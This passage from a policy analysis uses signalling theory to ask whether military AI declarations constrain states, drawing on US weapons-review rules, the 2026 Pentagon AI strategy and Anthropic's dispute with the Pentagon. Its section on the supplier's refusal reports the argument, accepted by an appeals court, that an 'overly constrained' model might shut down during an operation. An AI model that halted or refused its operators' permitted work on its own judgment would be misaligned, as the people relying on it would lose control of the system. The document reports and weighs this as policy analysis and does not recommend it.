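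Governments were least willing to accept limits on AI in nuclear weapons. REAIM's expert commission recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use them, but the A Coruña text does not mention the subject. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 United Nations resolution about AI and nuclear weapons.

### When a signature tells others something

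Suppose half of all states are careful with military AI and half are reckless, and outsiders can't tell them apart. Signing a declaration brings either kind goodwill. If signing has no drawbacks, both kinds sign, and an observer who sees a signature still puts the chance that the state is careful at 50%.

Now suppose signing also brings inspections. Any state that hosts them loses 1 unit. Inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a reckless state, which then loses 6 units through sanctions or having to withdraw weapons.

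| Payoff from signing | Careful state | Reckless state |
|---|---|---|
| Without inspections | 2 | 2 |
| With inspections | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 − (0.5 × 6) = −2 |

Only careful states now gain by signing, so an observer can infer from a signature that a state is careful. Inspectors don't have to catch every reckless state for this to hold. If they catch one with probability *p*, its payoff from signing is 1 − 6*p*, which is negative whenever *p* is above about 17%.

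A declaration can help distinguish reckless states from restrained ones when signing it burdens the reckless ones more. If the burden were the same for every state, both kinds would sign at 1 unit and neither would sign at 3. A promise to forgo a weapon can separate the two kinds if others can verify it, because a state that planned to rely on the weapon gives up more than one that never wanted it.

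Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) distinguishes four ways in which a sender can make a signal credible by accepting a cost. Applied to military AI, they look like this:

| Type of cost | When the state pays | Possible example | Closest provision in the current texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start, whatever it does later | Building an independent test range | Promises to test, with no minimum |
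| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its word | A law that bars the use of unreviewed weapons | Public endorsement of terms too vague for a clear breach |
| Instalment | Repeatedly, over years | Hosting yearly inspections | Voluntary visits and information-sharing |
| Reducible | At the start, but good conduct recovers some of it | Monitoring equipment that pays for itself by preventing accidents | General calls for monitoring and safeguards |

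*Decoding Intentions*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats costly signals as a tool of AI policy but warns of tension between transparency and security. This tension is a serious problem for weapons, because a state that let a rival examine its targeting software might show the rival how to fool it. If this raised the burden of hosting inspections from 1 unit to 3, even careful states would lose by signing, so none would sign. Governments would need to reveal how carefully they review systems without revealing how the systems work, for example by publishing the number of weapons that failed review.

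States could cheat on declarations about military AI. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is meant to indicate. A promise to keep a human in charge of a drone is very easy to fake, because the drone looks the same from outside whatever software it runs, and an update can change how much the operator decides.

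States' signatures on military AI declarations are better evidence of their alliances than of their weapons use. In February 2023 China endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague but not the American Declaration presented at the same summit, although endorsing either would have required little of it. Amber Wang of the *South China Morning Post* noted that the Declaration's supporters included many key American partners. China seems to have chosen according to whose initiative it was. Libya, which has rival governments and armed forces, also endorsed the Declaration, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). Its endorsement is weak evidence that senior officials control what all those forces use.

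When signing a declaration has few consequences for a state, a refusal can be more informative than a signature. The United States endorsed the summit texts of 2023 and 2024 but rejected the one in 2026, losing some goodwill. It may have objected to the more specific promises, or it may have wanted to show that it no longer supported this kind of agreement. Its own policies changed at about the same time, which makes an objection to the promises more plausible.

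### American weapons reviews

The strongest evidence that a military AI pledge affected official procedure is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which dates from 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons must perform reliably under realistic conditions, and commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The 2023 revision also requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles, so engineers and programme managers had to consider the principles when preparing a weapon for review.

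The directive lets the deputy secretary waive either review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense reported. Human Rights Watch (2023), which has long campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons, acknowledged that the department was serious about its procedures but called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers. There is no public count of the weapons that reviewers have changed or rejected, so it is hard to tell whether the reviews are demanding.

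The directive's scope is also in doubt, because it covers weapon systems, while much military AI analyses images and proposes targets for people to approve. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Otherwise, an armed force could follow the directive for its drones while using lightly reviewed software to decide where to send them.

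Other endorsers have written rules too. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, cites a British defence publication from November 2024 that calls for "appropriate human oversight" of AI. Britain issued it a year after endorsing the Declaration, so the Declaration could have influenced it. But NATO had adopted its own principles for military AI in 2021, and Britain was already working on the subject. To show that the Declaration had an effect, a researcher would have to find its wording in the British rules or show from internal papers that it changed them.

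### Speed as a priority

The United States began to weaken some of these safeguards in 2025. That May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts of about half at the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons. The department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, then made speed its explicit priority. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, it told staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

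Several instructions in the strategy affect how the department tests and buys AI:

- It lists rules on testing and certification among possible "blockers" to rapid deployment. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Suppliers should be able to deliver new models within 30 days of public release, and this will be a "primary procurement criterion".
- Officials had 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.
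- The section on "Responsible AI" contains none of the five principles. Instead, it bars models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses.

The 2020 principles and Directive 3000.09 are department policies rather than statutes, so the board could apparently waive requirements based on them. A 30-day delivery target permits careful testing but leaves much less time for it.

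President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, cancelled a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the change, notes that the old policy came with a framework that banned certain uses and set out steps to protect rights. The new memorandum keeps the substance of some of the 2020 principles, since it still requires AI to be reliable and controllable and calls for rigorous testing. It also holds commanders accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties but, like the rules for civilian agencies, gives nobody a right to sue.

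The memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Meanwhile, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The department may still be debating the directive, but it is advancing its plans for using autonomous weapons before the public has seen the new limits.

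Neither the January strategy nor the June memorandum mentions the Political Declaration. The United States, which wrote it, changed the underlying policies without formally withdrawing its endorsement or explaining how the new policies fit with the Declaration. This would have been harder if the endorsement had constrained US policy.

Congress could make some limits more durable than the international text did. In 2026, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If such rules become law, the Barrier Removal Board will not be able to waive them.

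### A supplier's refusal

The most costly signal about military AI in 2026 came from a company, Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that the surveillance would violate fundamental rights. After months of negotiation failed, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Trump ordered a government-wide ban. Anthropic estimates its losses in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

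Courts have split on the government's response. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the wider ban, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an "overly constrained" model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail.

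The dispute does not prove that the Pentagon planned to use the models in the ways Anthropic feared, because officials may have objected mainly to a private company deciding which lawful operations it would support. The June memorandum addresses that concern by requiring that no company be able to disable a system that American forces depend on.

Few outside checks remain on the Defense Department's use of AI. The civilian agencies' public AI inventories do not cover its systems, and neither court ruled on whether autonomous weapons meet the department's own principles. Suppliers' terms were one of the few limits that someone outside government could enforce, and "any lawful use" contracts remove that limit. Because no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, a use can be lawful even if the supplier considers its model too unreliable for the task.

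### AI in combat

Reliable information about AI targeting in war is scarce, and the best of it comes from the armed forces themselves. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed that computer vision had helped find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. The United States had launched the Political Declaration a year earlier. Israel's military said in November 2023 that a system called the Gospel helped it produce targets quickly in Gaza, and that analysts checked the system's recommendations. Israel is not on Spain's list of states that endorsed the A Coruña text.

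Both armed forces say people review what the software proposes. Neither has published enough to show how long reviewers spend on each target, how often they reject one, or how many mistakes they miss. If reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds, human control could fail the same way as the review of fraud alerts in a welfare office.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* mentions AI-powered systems in more recent American operations in Venezuela and Iran, but gives too little detail to establish whether the software selected targets or whether the department's principles affected how commanders used it.

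### Shared expectations without verification

Defenders argue that a declaration can be useful even if nobody can verify compliance. CNAS, a Washington think tank, saw the Political Declaration as a sign of a growing consensus that would make military AI safer and more stable. Steene and Jenks called it a first step towards strong international norms. In March 2024 the State Department brought together 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsing states planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

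This argument holds where states have the same interests. Two navies that operate drones in the same strait both want to avoid collisions. If they agree on how a drone should signal that it has lost contact with its operator, neither gains by lying, so the agreement can work without penalties. The A Coruña text includes several measures of this kind, such as crisis communication and shared definitions of what AI systems do. Allies that fight together also benefit from similar testing standards, because one country's faulty targeting software could kill another's soldiers.

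A declaration is a much weaker signal where restraint would put a state at a disadvantage. Suppose two rivals would both be safer if each spent an extra year testing an autonomous weapon, but each would gain an advantage by fielding it first. Even if both believe testing is good, each is still tempted to field the weapon early, and neither can see whether the other is still testing. The Pentagon's strategy describes military AI as this kind of race.

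Defenders of the declarations can also draw on world-polity research, which holds that officials can absorb a model without any penalty or reward. A defence ministry that appoints a responsible AI officer, as the A Coruña text suggests, employs someone whose job depends on continuing the reviews. The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored United Nations resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. These are real signs of persistence, but decoupling would also produce meetings and appointments, since a ministry can add an office without giving it power over any weapon.

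### Evidence that would settle the question

The best evidence would come from states that had no process for reviewing weapons before they endorsed a declaration. If such a state then created one, and its reviewers delayed or rejected weapons that the armed forces wanted, the declaration may have changed practice. The evidence would be stronger if officials had cited the declaration when they set up the process. The United States is a poor test because its reviews began in 2012.

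American policy since January 2026 makes it possible to check whether review has become a professional habit, because programme managers can now ask the Barrier Removal Board to waive testing rules. If most of them keep testing as before, even when a waiver would save months, the habit has formed. If testing shrinks wherever no statute requires it, the earlier practice depended on political support. A congressional auditor could tell which has happened from the board's decisions and the test schedules, without publishing any weapon's design.

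Allies' behaviour would help show whether the shared expectations are real. Governments that take the promises seriously should object when another endorser abandons them, or limit the data they share with it, even if this strains an alliance. Diplomatic records and joint operating rules could show whether any government has done so since the Pentagon changed its policy.
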